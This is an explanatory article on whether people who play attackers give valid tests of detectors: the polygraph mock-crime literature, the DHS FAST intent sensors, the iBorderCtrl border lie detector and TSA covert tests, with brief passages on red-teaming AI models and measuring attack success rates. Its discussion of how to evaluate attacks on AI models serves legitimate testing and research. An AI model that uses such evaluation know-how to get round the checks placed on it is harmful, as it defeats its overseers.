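# Do People Playing Attackers Give a Valid Test of Detection Systems and AI Models?

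## How detectors are tested with simulated attackers

In security work, a detector is anything that sorts cases into threatening and harmless, such as an airport screener, a psychological questionnaire, a polygraph, or a program that reads the messages people send to an AI model. To estimate how often a detector catches attackers, the people who run it usually have someone play one. For example, a student takes money from a desk on a researcher's instructions and then denies it under questioning, or a government inspector puts an imitation bomb in a suitcase. In the trials of FAST, an American programme to detect harmful intent from bodily signs, volunteers played people with harmful intentions. Companies that build AI models pay people to try to get the models to give dangerous help. All of these are simulated attackers, meaning people or programs that imitate an attacker on the tester's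 instructions, whereas a genuine attacker has a harmful aim of their own and was not recruited by a tester.

Researchers use simulated attackers because real ones are hard to recruit. Spies, hijackers and bombers are few, they do not volunteer for research, and often nobody knows who they are until they have acted. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by a committee of American scientists, noted that nobody had systematically tested spies and terrorists, and that doing so would be difficult.

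Old case files don't easily solve this problem because they seldom show who was guilty. Orne (1972), in *Implications of laboratory research for the detection of deception*, gave the example of an examiner who has run 1,000 tests with the polygraph, an instrument that records reactions such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. The examiner later hears of two mistakes and concludes that he is right more than 99% of the time. He is assuming that every verdict nobody contradicted was correct. But police tend to stop investigating a suspect who passes, so a guilty person who beats the test will probably never be counted as an error.

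Relying on confessions to establish who was guilty can also overstate the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council gave a hypothetical example in which 300 guilty suspects take the test, and 200 fail and 100 pass. Police press harder on those who fail, and 30% of them confess, compared with 10% of those who pass. That gives 60 confessions from suspects who failed and 10 from those who passed. A researcher who treats only confessed cases as proven would find that the polygraph caught 60 of 70 guilty suspects, or 86%, when it actually caught 200 of 300, or 67%.

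A tester who recruits an attacker knows who took the money because the tester sent them to take it. Orne listed other conveniences: the examiner needs no background on the suspect, every suspect faces questions about the same crime, and the researcher decides how many guilty and innocent people take part.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of attackers that the detector flags | A checkpoint stops 30 of 40 inspectors who carry hidden knives: 75% |
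| False alarm rate | The share of harmless cases that the detector flags | The same checkpoint pulls aside 50 of 1,000 ordinary passengers: 5% |
| Base rate | The share of attackers among all the cases a detector sees | Ten spies among 10,000 employees: 0.1% |
| Ground truth | Independent knowledge of which cases are attackers and which are not | The tester keeps a list of the bags that hold knives |
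| Construct validity | Whether a test measures the property it claims to measure | A sensor sold as a detector of hostile intent lacks it if it reacts to anyone who is nervous |
| External validity | Whether a result holds for people and settings outside the test | A result from students in a laboratory has it if smugglers at a port give the same result |

Medical and polygraph research usually calls the detection rate "sensitivity" and a false alarm a "false positive". Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for the detection and false alarm rates. Orne imagined an office of 100 people, one of them a thief, who all take a polygraph test and pass. The examiner is right about 99 of them and raises no false alarms, but the test is useless because it misses the thief.

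The base rate, or the share of people tested who are guilty, affects how likely a flagged person is to be guilty. The National Research Council considered a test that catches 80% of deceivers and wrongly flags about 16% of truthful people. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, the test would flag 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 are guilty. Among 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, it would flag about 1,606, of whom eight are spies. Trials need a fair number of attackers to produce a usable estimate of the detection rate, so their base rates are much higher than those in routine screening. In every polygraph study available to the National Research Council, the share of guilty people was far above what an employer screening for spies would encounter.

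### The equal-signals assumption

Most detectors reduce what they observe to a score. A polygraph examiner adds up points for the bodily reactions to each question, and a classifier, a program that sorts text or images, outputs a probability. Attackers score higher on average than harmless people, but the two groups overlap, so someone has to choose a threshold above which everyone is flagged. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and sonar during and after the Second World War, treats the distance between the two groups' scores separately from the choice of threshold. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more harmless people, and moving it doesn't change how well the detector can tell the groups apart.

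A trial with simulated attackers measures how well a detector distinguishes them from harmless people. To apply the result to real attackers, the tester has to assume that they give the detector the same distribution of signals as the simulated ones. The simulated attackers don't need to be wicked, frightened or clever, as long as the detector would receive the same signals from real attackers. An X-ray machine, for example, shows a steel knife in an inspector's bag just as it shows one in a hijacker's. The assumption is harder to justify for a sensor that detects signs of fear, because the inspector has little to be afraid of.

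Some invented numbers, which serve only as an illustration, show how much hangs on this. Let the scores of harmless people follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the scores of attackers follow a curve of the same width with a mean of *d*. The tester sets the threshold so that 10% of harmless people exceed it, which puts it at 1.28. The detection rate is the part of the attackers' curve that lies above that point:

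detection rate = 1 − Φ(1.28 − *d*)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. If the trial volunteers score on average 1.5 standard deviations above harmless people, the threshold is 0.22 below the volunteers' average and the detector catches 59% of them. If genuine attackers score on average only 0.5 above harmless people, the threshold is 0.78 above the attackers' average and the detector catches 22%.

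The trial would yield 59% in either case, and its data could not reveal the lower figure because no real attacker took part. In a crowd of 10,000 that included ten attackers, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch two attackers, instead of the six its owner would expect from the trial.

A trial can also underestimate the detection rate. If genuine attackers gave themselves away more than volunteers do, with a separation of 2.5, the same threshold would catch 89% of them. The false alarm rate depends on a separate assumption, which gets less attention, that the harmless people in the trial resemble those outside it. Real travellers may be late, and innocent suspects may fear a false accusation. If that raises their scores by half a standard deviation above those of the innocent volunteers, the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 22%.

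### How the signals come apart

Simulated attackers can differ from real ones in their motives, what they stand to lose, who they are, what instructions they have, how they prepare and adapt, and whether anyone involved knows the attack is a test.

Volunteers' motivation alone can determine whether a detector succeeds in a test. In a card experiment that Orne described, volunteers picked a numbered card and then answered no to every number, including their own. The polygraph picked out the chosen card hardly more often than chance. A second group did the same after hearing in a short recording that only intelligent and mature people had the self-control to fool a lie detector. This time the polygraph did far better than chance. The polygraph and the lie were the same for both groups, so a detection rate from either group reflects what the volunteers were told as much as how well the polygraph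 works.

Realistic stakes are harder to create in a laboratory than a motive of this sort. A volunteer who fails loses a bonus or a little pride, while a suspect may go to prison. Orne thought that, other things being equal, these higher stakes would make people easier to catch in real interrogations than in the laboratory. But high stakes also frighten innocent people, and the polygraph does not distinguish their fear from that of the guilty. Whether high stakes make the test more accurate depends on how far they separate the responses of guilty and innocent people, and laboratory studies provide little evidence about this because they cannot threaten anyone with prison.

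Results may also depend on who takes part. The National Research Council asked whether the people most likely to commit an offence react like everyone else, and whether results would hold for people from other cultural backgrounds. It also described a dropout problem that more realism would make worse. If researchers assigned people to lie when the stakes were really high, more of the assigned liars than of the truth-tellers would probably drop out, and the liars who stayed would be those least troubled by lying.

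The instructions given to simulated attackers can change which detection method looks better. Orne and a colleague questioned volunteers about a card they had drawn, with the numbers either in random order or in sequence. Sequential order did much worse, because volunteers could see their number coming and defeated the test by deliberately reacting to a wrong one. A working examiner would have asked them to explain that reaction. So the researchers made some cards blank and told volunteers to convince the examiner that they had drawn a blank. Faking a reaction to a wrong number no longer helped, and sequential order did at least as well as random order. In AI testing, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that different instructions to automated attackers changed the attacks they generated and the harms the tests uncovered.

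Genuine attackers can also study a detector for months, practise against it, and change their method when they learn what it reacts to, whereas most volunteers encounter it only once. The National Research Council expected spies and terrorists to look for ways to beat the polygraph, perhaps ways that no researcher had studied. Such methods lower the measured detection rate only if people in the trial use them, so a trial without them can make the detector look better than it is. Practice also seems to help. Orne reported that people who had seen evidence that they could beat the polygraph were much harder to catch in later tests. The separation between the curves can therefore shrink after the trials have ended and the detector is in service.

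A screener who expects an inspector watches more closely, and a volunteer playing the attacker knows that getting caught has no serious consequences. Testers can avoid the first problem by keeping the test secret from the screener. The National Research Council suggested, as one possible design, training actors to lie and sending them to polygraph examiners as ordinary applicants for sensitive jobs, though the actors would still know it was a test. The council found no field experiment in the polygraph literature that had varied who was lying, or any other factor.

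No series of trials can cover every kind of attacker and every trick, so confidence beyond the trials has to rest on construct validity, meaning a sound explanation of why the detector works. X-ray screening has a good explanation. Physicists know how materials show up in an image, so they have grounds to expect that a machine will reveal an object disguised in a way no trial has included. The explanation for the polygraph is much weaker. Orne cited an experiment by Kugelmass, Lieblich and Bergman in which volunteers had to answer yes to every card number. They lied each time except when the question named their own card, but their strongest reaction came with that one true answer, so the polygraph was picking up something other than lying. Without a sound theory of what it picks up, no one can say whether a terrorist would show it.

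### Finding a weakness and estimating a rate

Most of these difficulties don't matter when the tester only wants to know whether a weakness exists, because one success is enough to show that it does. If an inspector gets an imitation bomb past a checkpoint, then someone can get a bomb past that checkpoint by the same method, regardless of how the inspector felt, who recruited him or whether he resembles a terrorist.

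An imitation threat must have the properties that the detector would sense in the real object. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), an audit for the US Congress, examined covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers. When a test item got through, TSA inspectors did not record equipment failure as a cause. They explained that the item might have been badly made, in which case a machine that was working properly should have ignored it.

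Failing to find a weakness proves much less than finding one. If a method works once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − 0.99^*K*. Twenty tries will expose the weakness only 18% of the time, while 392 tries will expose it about 98% of the time, a figure given in a Stanford AIMS Lab textbook on measuring AI systems. A tester looking for weaknesses should therefore try as often as the budget allows. But a tester who counts all 392 tries as one attack and reports a 98% attack success rate makes a defence that stops 99% of tries look as if it stops almost none.

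The TSA wanted its covert tests both to find vulnerabilities and to measure performance, which are different tasks. Its inspectors chose airports by the likelihood of a terrorist attack, which makes sense when looking for vulnerabilities but does not show how often real attackers would be caught on average. GAO accepted that the national tests of 2002 to 2007 had found vulnerabilities. It refused to treat them as a measure of performance because the TSA had not used probability sampling, in which every unit has a known chance of selection.

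The agency later divided the work between two offices. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that one looked for vulnerabilities anywhere in the screening system, while the other checked whether screeners followed their procedures. It also reports that detection rates from an earlier programme were unreliable. In June 2019, the agency's head told Congress about Index testing, a new effort meant to track the effectiveness of checkpoint screening over time (Pekoske, *Statement of David P. Pekoske*, 2019).

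Proper sampling makes the result representative of checkpoints and days, but the inspectors are representative of terrorists only if the equal-signals assumption holds and their mix of attacks matches that of terrorists. Suppose a checkpoint stops 90% of guns and 30% of liquid explosives (invented figures again). A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 60%, but if every real attacker brings liquids, the true rate is 30%. The Stanford AIMS Lab similarly points out that the success rate of attacks on AI models depends on the distribution of attackers' goals that the tester assumes.

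A repeated test can still be useful when its absolute detection rate is wrong. If the inspectors and their imitation bombs stay the same from year to year, a rise in the detection rate probably means better screening, unless the screeners have learned to spot the imitations. Orne took much the same view of laboratory experiments. He gave little weight to their detection rates but valued them for comparing what makes people easier or harder to catch. His own card experiments showed that these comparisons have limits too, since one change in the volunteers' task eliminated one questioning method's advantage over the other.

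## Sensors for harmful intent, tested on volunteers playing a part

Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) was a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) research programme that tried to identify people who intended harm before they acted. The department began it around 2007 and hoped to use it at checkpoints, border crossings and large public events. FAST was meant to detect a state of mind rather than a weapon, so its trials depended heavily on the equal-signals assumption, which here meant that volunteers playing attackers would show the same physical reactions as real attackers.

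Biesecker, who covered a demonstration in 2008 for the trade newspaper *Defense Daily*, described a mobile laboratory with two main instruments and no sensors that touched the person. A thermal camera tracked changes in body heat while the person stood still and answered an officer's questions. A laser device called BioLIDAR followed small movements of the skin on the neck and face, which software used to work out breathing and heartbeat. The team planned to add cameras for facial expressions that last only an instant, measurements of the pupils, and a chemical sensor for body odours that change with emotion. According to Drogin (2010), in *'Mal-intent' may be the future of security*, by 2010 the team was also looking at using the balance board from a Nintendo games console to detect fidgeting.

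Software combined the readings into a judgement about the person. In 2008 this took about a minute and still needed a human operator. If the readings fitted the pattern for harmful intent, the person went on to secondary screening, where an officer asked more questions and could use further sensors. Robert Burns, who managed the programme, described it as an aid to the officer's decision. A false alarm would therefore usually mean some delay and loss of privacy for the traveller.

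DHS called what it was looking for "malintent". *A Slow March towards Thought Crime* (Rogers, 2014) quotes a departmental presentation that defined it as the mental state of people who intend to harm citizens or infrastructure. In theory, this intention shows in reactions of the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary functions such as heartbeat and sweating. The polygraph rests on a similar idea. Supporters of FAST argued that it would do better than the polygraph because it took many more measurements, which would let it distinguish a traveller afraid of missing a flight from one planning an attack.

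There was little science behind using sensors to detect harmful intent. In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, declared that no scientific evidence supported inferring a person's future behaviour or intent (Weinberger, 2010, *Intent to deceive?*). Paul Ekman, an authority on fleeting facial expressions who advised DHS on FAST, told Biesecker that a machine might one day read intent from such expressions, but that nobody had yet done the research.

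### The Maryland volunteers and their instructions

In September 2008, 140 paid volunteers passed one at a time through the FAST trailers at an equestrian centre in Maryland. Simonite (2008), in *'Pre-crime' detector shows promise*, quoted DHS spokesman John Verrico as saying that the system was about 78% accurate at detecting malintent and 80% at detecting deception.

It isn't clear what he meant by accuracy. If he meant overall accuracy, the system classified 109 of the 140 volunteers correctly. If half the volunteers played attackers (the press accounts don't give the split), the system could have caught all 70 of them and correctly cleared 39 of the other 70, a false alarm rate of 44%. It could also have caught only 39 of the attackers and raised no false alarms. With so few people, the 78% also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

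Accounts of what the volunteers had to do also differ. Simonite wrote that some had instructions to "act shifty, be evasive, deceptive and hostile". Biesecker wrote that some received items to smuggle past the officers, and that the volunteers knew only that they were part of a security screening demonstration. Solomon gave the most detail in *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'*, writing that each volunteer had one of three roles: no malintent, malintent without a device, or malintent with smuggling. Volunteers in the smuggling role had to get a "disruptive device" past the sensors without triggering a flag.

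The department's privacy impact assessment, which explains what personal information a US agency's project collects, supports the smuggling version. According to Weinberger's *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S*, the assessment describes tests in which researchers instruct some people to carry out a "disruptive act", which fits the items and the device in the other two reports. Simonite's wording was probably a loose summary of the roles. However, none of these accounts reproduces the script the volunteers heard, and some volunteers may have received both kinds of instruction.

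If the volunteers did have to act shifty, the trial tested whether sensors can recognise acting. A person told to do this imitates their idea of a suspicious character, perhaps by looking away, hesitating or answering curtly. A real attacker tries to suppress those signs, so he may seem calmer than the average traveller. The volunteers could therefore score far higher than harmless people even if real attackers would score no higher than harmless people. Readers of the blog Schneier on Security (2008) raised this objection within days, and one complained that DHS was building a detector for honest people who try to seem evil.

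Asking volunteers to smuggle a device comes closer to testing intent. The volunteer has something to hide, a goal the officer can block and a reason to look ordinary. Any physical signs that reveal him are involuntary, as a real smuggler's would be. But the device came from the people running the test, it can't hurt anyone, and the worst that can happen to him is a longer conversation with a guard. He hasn't spent weeks preparing and he doesn't expect to die. He also has no harmful intent for a sensor to detect, because he intends only to follow an instruction for pay and keep quiet about it for a few minutes.

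The trial also seems to have had no volunteers who were hiding something innocent, such as an embarrassing medicine, though any real queue contains such people. In the roles that Solomon lists, only people with malintent had a secret to keep. Without the other group, the trial could not distinguish a sensor that reacted to harmful intent from one that reacted to secrecy or to the effort of deceiving an officer. The department's figures for malintent and deception were almost the same, as one would expect if the sensors were detecting the same thing in both cases, but this does not prove that they were.

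### Field tests and objections

DHS then tested FAST in the field. In May 2011 Weinberger reported that the first round had finished at the end of March, in a large venue in the north-eastern United States that was not an airport. The department kept the location secret because it feared that publicity could affect the outcome. By then it was claiming an accuracy of around 70% in laboratory tests, lower than the figure from Maryland. Chance or a harder test could explain a difference of that size.

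Verrico told her that he could not comment on performance because analysts were still working on the field results, and that more tests would follow. DHS later refused to publish the results, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which obtained documents about FAST under freedom-of-information law.

McCullagh (2011), in *Homeland Security moves forward with 'pre-crime' detection*, described a more inventive plan from one of those documents, which was to pay people with food service experience to work at a one-day VIP event. Some would act normally, while others would show malintent, such as by smuggling in a recording device. Staff at a real event have ordinary reasons to be hurried or tense, so this trial could have given a more believable false alarm rate than a walk through a trailer. But it would not have brought the test much closer to real attackers, because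 a waiter who hides a recorder on instructions is not planning to hurt anyone.

Tom Ormerod, a psychologist at Lancaster University, doubted that role-players represent real terrorists. He also told Weinberger that passengers and screeners would behave differently once they knew about a test, and that even a fingerprint or iris scan at immigration raises the heart rate of most legitimate travellers. Yet he was encouraged that DHS was gathering data before it committed to a policy. By contrast, the department had put SPOT, a programme of officers who watch passengers' behaviour, into airports across the country without first validating the science, as GAO had complained a year earlier in a review that Weinberger also covered.

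Ormerod thought that the FAST tests could lay the groundwork for a randomised, controlled, double-blind study. Researchers would choose at random which volunteers played attackers, and the screeners would not know who had been chosen, so their expectations would not affect the result. This would not answer his doubt about role-playing, because the attackers would still be volunteers playing a part.

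Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, rejected the programme's premise, saying nobody had demonstrated that malicious intent produces distinctive bodily signs. He expected FAST to flag so many innocent people that a busy airport could not use it. Solomon quotes him comparing the problem to poker, where some players have no "tell" that reliably gives away their intentions, and tells vary among the players who have them.

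In a statement to McCullagh in October 2011, DHS told its critics that the research was preliminary and that it had no plans to buy or deploy the technology. It also said that the sensors detect signs of stress, "which are often associated with intent to do harm". This claim is much weaker than the theory of malintent, and by making it DHS conceded much of Aftergood's point. If the sensors measure stress, they can find attackers only to the extent that attackers are more stressed than the people around them, and tests on volunteers with a harmless device cannot show whether real attackers are.

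### One attacker in ten million travellers

A short calculation shows how serious the false alarms could be. It uses a detection rate of 78%, which is generous because it assumes that real attackers react as the volunteers did. Simonite, Solomon and Weinberger give no false alarm rate, so the calculation uses 22%, which would be the rate if the system was equally accurate with attackers and harmless people. It also assumes that one traveller in ten million is an attacker, which is an invented figure like the others here. On average, ten million travellers would then divide as follows.

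| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers (1) | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Harmless travellers (9,999,999) | about 2,200,000 | about 7,800,000 |

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the chance that a flagged person is an attacker is:

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 0.78 / 2,200,001, or about 1 in 2.8 million

A flagged traveller is about 3.5 times as likely to be an attacker as a traveller picked at random. But officers would have to question 2.2 million harmless people for a 78% chance of questioning the one attacker. At ten minutes each, this would take about 367,000 hours, or more than 180 years of full-time work for one officer.

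Secondary screening would clear most of these people but still leave many. If it were as accurate as the first stage and its errors were independent of the first stage's, about 484,000 harmless travellers would be flagged at both stages, and the chance of flagging the attacker at both would drop to 61%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because someone whose heart races in front of the first officer will probably still be nervous in front of the second.

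For one in a hundred flagged people to be an attacker, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 130,000 with the detection rate unchanged. DHS could not achieve this just by raising the threshold, because with bell-shaped score curves like those in the earlier example, a threshold that strict would catch only about 0.3% of attackers.

A trial the size of the one in Maryland also could not show that a system was good enough. Even if all 140 volunteers had been harmless and FAST had flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still plausibly have been 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 130,000, researchers would need to screen roughly 390,000 harmless people without a false alarm. That would be expensive but possible, because harmless travellers are easy to find and don't have to be played by volunteers.

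### Detectors that learn from actors

Developers can also use simulated attackers to build a detector. In Maryland, the researchers used the volunteers' reactions as baselines for judging the sensors and algorithms, which they planned to improve through two more rounds of 200 people each.

DHS's *Data Collection for the Centralized Hostile Intent Project* (2015) describes a later project that filmed trained actors posing as passengers at the airport in Providence, Rhode Island. The actors performed scenes based on situations that the TSA regards as possible evidence of high-risk behaviour. One aim was to find out whether officers could observe the relevant behaviour as well on live video as in person. Actors are suitable for that test. If the script calls for an actor to keep glancing at a guard, the researchers know the glances are there and can check whether the officer notices them.

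The project also aimed to create a dataset for research on software that detects hostile intent, but the method is circular for that purpose. The footage shows how the TSA thinks hostile passengers behave, so software can score well on it by matching the TSA's expectations, whether or not hostile passengers really behave that way. The project's privacy rules also required staff to delete the footage around any moment when an officer approached a real passenger during a scene, so the dataset would lose even the few cases in which a real person had attracted attention.

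The European Union provided about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a project that trained a lie detector on role-players. Under the plan, travellers from outside the EU would register before their trip and answer questions from an animated border guard on a screen while a camera filmed their faces. Software would estimate how likely they were to be lying, and a human guard at the border would see that estimate before making the final decision.

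The detector, as described in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018), divides the video into one-second slots and tracks 38 channels in each, including the state of the eyes and the angle of the face. An artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, scores each slot from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). The system averages the scores over each answer. An average of +0.05 or more counts as a lie, −0.05 or less counts as the truth, and anything in between gets no verdict.

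The designers believed that no single movement betrays a liar. Rather than specifying the signs of lying themselves, they trained the network to find telling combinations of movements in recordings of people who were lying and people who were not. They regarded this as a strength because the detector does not depend on a psychologist being right about a particular gesture. But the detector also lacks the kind of theory that supports X-ray screening, so users have less reason to trust it in cases that its training examples do not cover.

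The examples came from 32 people, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 30. Fifteen of them packed a suitcase with harmless holiday things and answered 13 questions truthfully under their own names. The other 17 received a false identity, a short life history and an invented relative in the EU, and an assistant hid a forbidden item in a perfume box in their luggage. Some had seeds, others had soap powder that stood in for drugs, and others had a test tube that supposedly held an infectious disease, along with a video about turning it into a weapon. The researchers varied the item to create different levels of emotion, but they did not report separate results for each. A still picture of a guard asked the questions in a synthetic voice, while a human operator decided when to ask the next one.

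O'Shea and colleagues first tested the network on people it had already learned from, using other moments in the same interviews, and it was right about 97% of the time. They then held back one truthful and one deceptive person, trained the network on the other 30 and tested it on those two. Over nine such tests, accuracy averaged 75.55% for truthful people and 73.66% for deceptive ones. These lower figures are the relevant ones at a border, where the software has no earlier recordings of known truths and lies from most travellers. They are also the basis of the 75% accuracy that The Intercept (2019) reported.

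Even those averages are uncertain. Accuracy for individual deceivers ranged from 10% to 100%, and for individual truth-tellers from 38% to 100%. A conventional 95% interval around the average for deceivers runs from about 47% to 100%, which includes chance. Accuracy across both groups combined was better than chance, but the researchers set the cut-off scores by hand using data from the same experiment, which tends to inflate accuracy.

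Seven of the 17 deceivers were women, compared with three of the 15 truth-tellers. A rule that classified every woman as deceptive and every man as truthful would therefore have been right about 19 of the 32 people, or 59%. Nothing shows that the network learned such a rule, but O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that the imbalance in gender and ethnicity might have influenced its performance.

The researchers expected a larger and better balanced sample to improve accuracy on unfamiliar people, and it probably would for unfamiliar role-players. But every deceiver had just memorised a false biography, including a surname and date of birth, while every truth-teller answered from their own life. The network may have learned what a face looks like when someone is trying to remember a script. A smuggler who travels on his own passport can answer most of the 13 questions truthfully and needs to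 lie only about the suitcase. Someone who has lived under a false name for years no longer has to try to remember it. Training on another thousand volunteers with the same instructions would make the network better at spotting people who are reciting, but it might still miss both of these travellers.

Poor role-playing therefore does more harm in training than in testing. If DHS had given its volunteers the wrong instructions, its test results for FAST would have been misleading, but the sensors might still have worked. A network trained on the wrong behaviour learns to detect that behaviour. Testing it on more people with the same instructions will not reveal the mistake, because they will be acting out the same wrong behaviour.

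The finished system would also have differed from the one in the experiment. The network had learned only from people who faced a neutral picture, but the designers planned an animated guard whose manner would change after each question according to the traveller's score. If the software misjudged an honest traveller's first answer, the guard could become sterner for the second, and the traveller might well react to that.

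The project's coordinator defended it as a combination of proven and new technologies that would make border checks more accurate and efficient. O'Shea and colleagues presented their experiment as a first stage, with raw data and networks that they had not yet tuned. The human guard was a further safeguard, since the software alone could not turn a traveller away. But if one traveller in a thousand were lying, and the system kept the accuracy it had with the volunteers, it would flag about 74 liars and 24,400 honest people in every 100,000. The guard would have no good way to tell which flags were correct. The Intercept reported that the documents released about the project were heavily redacted, with many pages blacked out entirely, so they gave outsiders little help in examining its reasoning.

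EU law allows such tools under conditions. The 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act classes polygraphs and similar tools for border and migration authorities as high-risk. It sets rules for the accuracy and human oversight of high-risk systems, and requires training and test data that are sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where the system will operate. On a strict reading, a border lie detector would need recordings of real travellers lying to real guards, with independent proof of who was lying. Such recordings are scarce for the same reasons that developers hire role-players.

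## The polygraph and the mock crime

In a mock crime, a volunteer commits a staged offence on instruction and then denies it under questioning. Polygraph researchers have used mock crimes since at least the 1970s, and they have also tried to check their results against real suspects. Polygraph research therefore offers far more evidence than work on the airport sensors or the border lie detector about whether volunteers can stand in for guilty people.

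### A staged theft from start to finish

The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *Test of a Mock Theft Scenario* (2001) describes one of these experiments in full. The institute, which taught polygraph methods to US government examiners, hired 32 people through a temporary employment agency and had half of them commit a mock theft. Most laboratories choose the thieves at random. The institute chose them only by when they arrived, which has much the same effect because guilt is still unrelated to a volunteer's character.

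A tape recording told each thief to go to an office and ask the secretary for a fictitious Mr Mitchell. The thief then waited out of sight until the secretary left, took an imitation diamond ring from a cash box in the desk, hid it on their person and came back within 15 minutes. The recording also told thieves to leave no fingerprints and to have an excuse ready if caught. Innocent volunteers heard that other people were stealing a ring, and spent 15 minutes in the lobby. Everyone received $50, and anyone who passed the polygraph received another $25. The bonus gave both groups a reason to seem innocent, as real suspects have, so the study avoided the flaw of trials that tell people to act suspiciously.

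Before asking about the theft, the examiner had each volunteer choose a number, reveal it, and then deny choosing it while connected to the machine. The examiner presented the result as proof that the technique worked. Examiners hope this kind of demonstration will worry the guilty and reassure the innocent.

The institute then gave a version of the comparison question test, the most widely used polygraph test in the world according to *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021). The examiner mixes relevant questions about the crime, such as "Did you take that ring?", with comparison questions about vaguer misdeeds, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" Almost everyone has, but the examiner steers people towards answering no, so nearly everyone lies or at least feels unsure. In theory, a guilty person reacts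 more strongly to the relevant questions and an innocent person to the comparison questions. Examiners score the differences and add up the scores. A total near the middle is inconclusive.

Three examiners who didn't know who was guilty scored the recordings. On average, they were right 55% of the time, were wrong 23% of the time, and had no opinion the other 22%. Their individual tallies show that they were right about thieves 71% of the time but about innocent volunteers only 40% of the time, and that they called innocent volunteers deceptive 35% of the time.

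An earlier experiment at the University of Utah, with essentially the same staged theft, had identified 87% of volunteers correctly. The institute calculated that if this was the true accuracy, a repeat with 32 people should reach at least 80% about nine times in ten. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why two teams following nearly the same script got results as different as 87% and 55%.

The institute suspected that some volunteers had misunderstood what to do. It repeated the experiment with people who first had to pass a mental competence check and a test on the instructions, which 21 of 60 candidates failed. Among those who took part, 66% of verdicts were right and 10% were wrong. The share of right verdicts was still below the institute's goal of 80%, so it did not accept the scenario as a standard research procedure.

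Choosing a mock crime by the accuracy it produces makes sense for comparing questioning techniques, because researchers can't tell which technique is better if volunteers barely react. *The comparison question polygraph test* (2015), for example, reports a mock crime with 250 paid volunteers that compared two kinds of comparison question. The examiner expected people to lie in answer to one kind and told them to lie in answer to the other, and neither kind was clearly more accurate. But choosing a mock crime this way is a poor way to measure how accurate the polygraph is, because if researchers keep only the staged crimes in which it does well, the accuracy they report partly reflects that choice. Police also can't exclude the third of suspects who are bad at following instructions, as researchers can with volunteers.

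### What a thief remembers

In a concealed information test, also called a guilty knowledge test, the examiner tries to find out whether a suspect recognises details of the crime. The suspect hears multiple-choice questions that only the culprit should be able to answer, such as whether the stolen case was red, green, blue, white or yellow. If the details haven't leaked, an innocent person has no reason to react most strongly to the right colour, so examiners can calculate the risk of a false alarm.

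But the culprit has to remember the details, and laboratories usually make sure of that. In 2003 Carmel, Dayan and colleagues examined what happens when they don't, in *Estimating the Validity of the Guilty Knowledge Test From Simulated Experiments*. Each of 84 students in Jerusalem went into a teaching assistant's office and stole a CD-ROM with an exam on it. Half followed the standard procedure, in which the researchers told them the colour of the case and where to find it, and asked them to notice the soft drink and newspaper on the desk and the portrait on the wall. After the theft these students had to name all the details, and the researchers reminded them of any they forgot. The other students knew only what to steal and from whom, and that the assistant would be back in five minutes.

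Half of each group took the test immediately, and the other half took it a week later. Anyone who seemed innocent received a bonus of about $2. The test had seven questions and measured changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating.

| | Standard theft | More realistic theft |
|---|---|---|
| Details recalled, out of seven | about 7 | about 4 |
| Thieves detected | 76% | 52% |
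| Separation from innocent people, in standard deviations | about 1.4 | about 0.7 |

The week's delay made almost no difference to recall or detection overall. The experiment had no innocent volunteers, so the separation in the last row depends on the assumption that innocent people would react no more strongly to the right answers than to the others.

The same assumption gives a false alarm rate, which Carmel and colleagues did not measure. For each question, they gave two points if the right answer produced the strongest of the five reactions and one point if it produced the second strongest. They counted anyone with at least seven of the 14 possible points as guilty. If an innocent person's reactions fall in random order, each question yields two points with probability 1/5, one point with probability 1/5 and none with probability 3/5. The probability of scoring at least seven points is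 then about 14%.

Forgetting seems to explain most of the lost accuracy. When the researchers analysed only the details each thief remembered, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Students recalled about 90% of the details central to the theft, such as the colour of the case, but only 66% of peripheral ones, such as the soft drink.

The researchers therefore recommended asking only about central details. Among students who committed the realistic theft and took the test immediately, using only the four central questions raised the separation from 0.79 to 1.18, about the same as for the standard theft. Among those tested a week later, it stayed at about 0.7. The detection rate for the students tested immediately rose from 52% to 90%, but that probably overstates the improvement, because if the cut-off was again half the maximum score, a four-question test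 would flag about 25% of innocent people instead of 14%.

Carmel and colleagues cite two studies of real criminal cases in which the test missed 42% and 20% of guilty suspects, compared with about 17% in laboratory studies under the best conditions. False alarms were about equally rare in both settings. Forgetting would produce this pattern, because it would make guilty suspects harder to detect without affecting the results of innocent ones. But examiners in the real cases asked each suspect only around two questions, straight after a comparison question test that may have dulled the suspects' reactions, so forgetting may not be the whole explanation.

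### Rewards, students and scoring rules

More realism made the concealed information test look less accurate, but it seems to make the comparison question test look more accurate. *Meta-analysis of Mock Crime Studies of the Control Question Polygraph Technique* (Kircher, Horowitz and Raskin, 1988) reviewed 14 experiments with the comparison question test, then called the control question test. The share of correct verdicts ranged from 71% to 100% for guilty volunteers and from 49% to 97% for innocent ones. Sampling error, meaning chance differences in who took part, accounted for only about 24% of the variation in accuracy between experiments.

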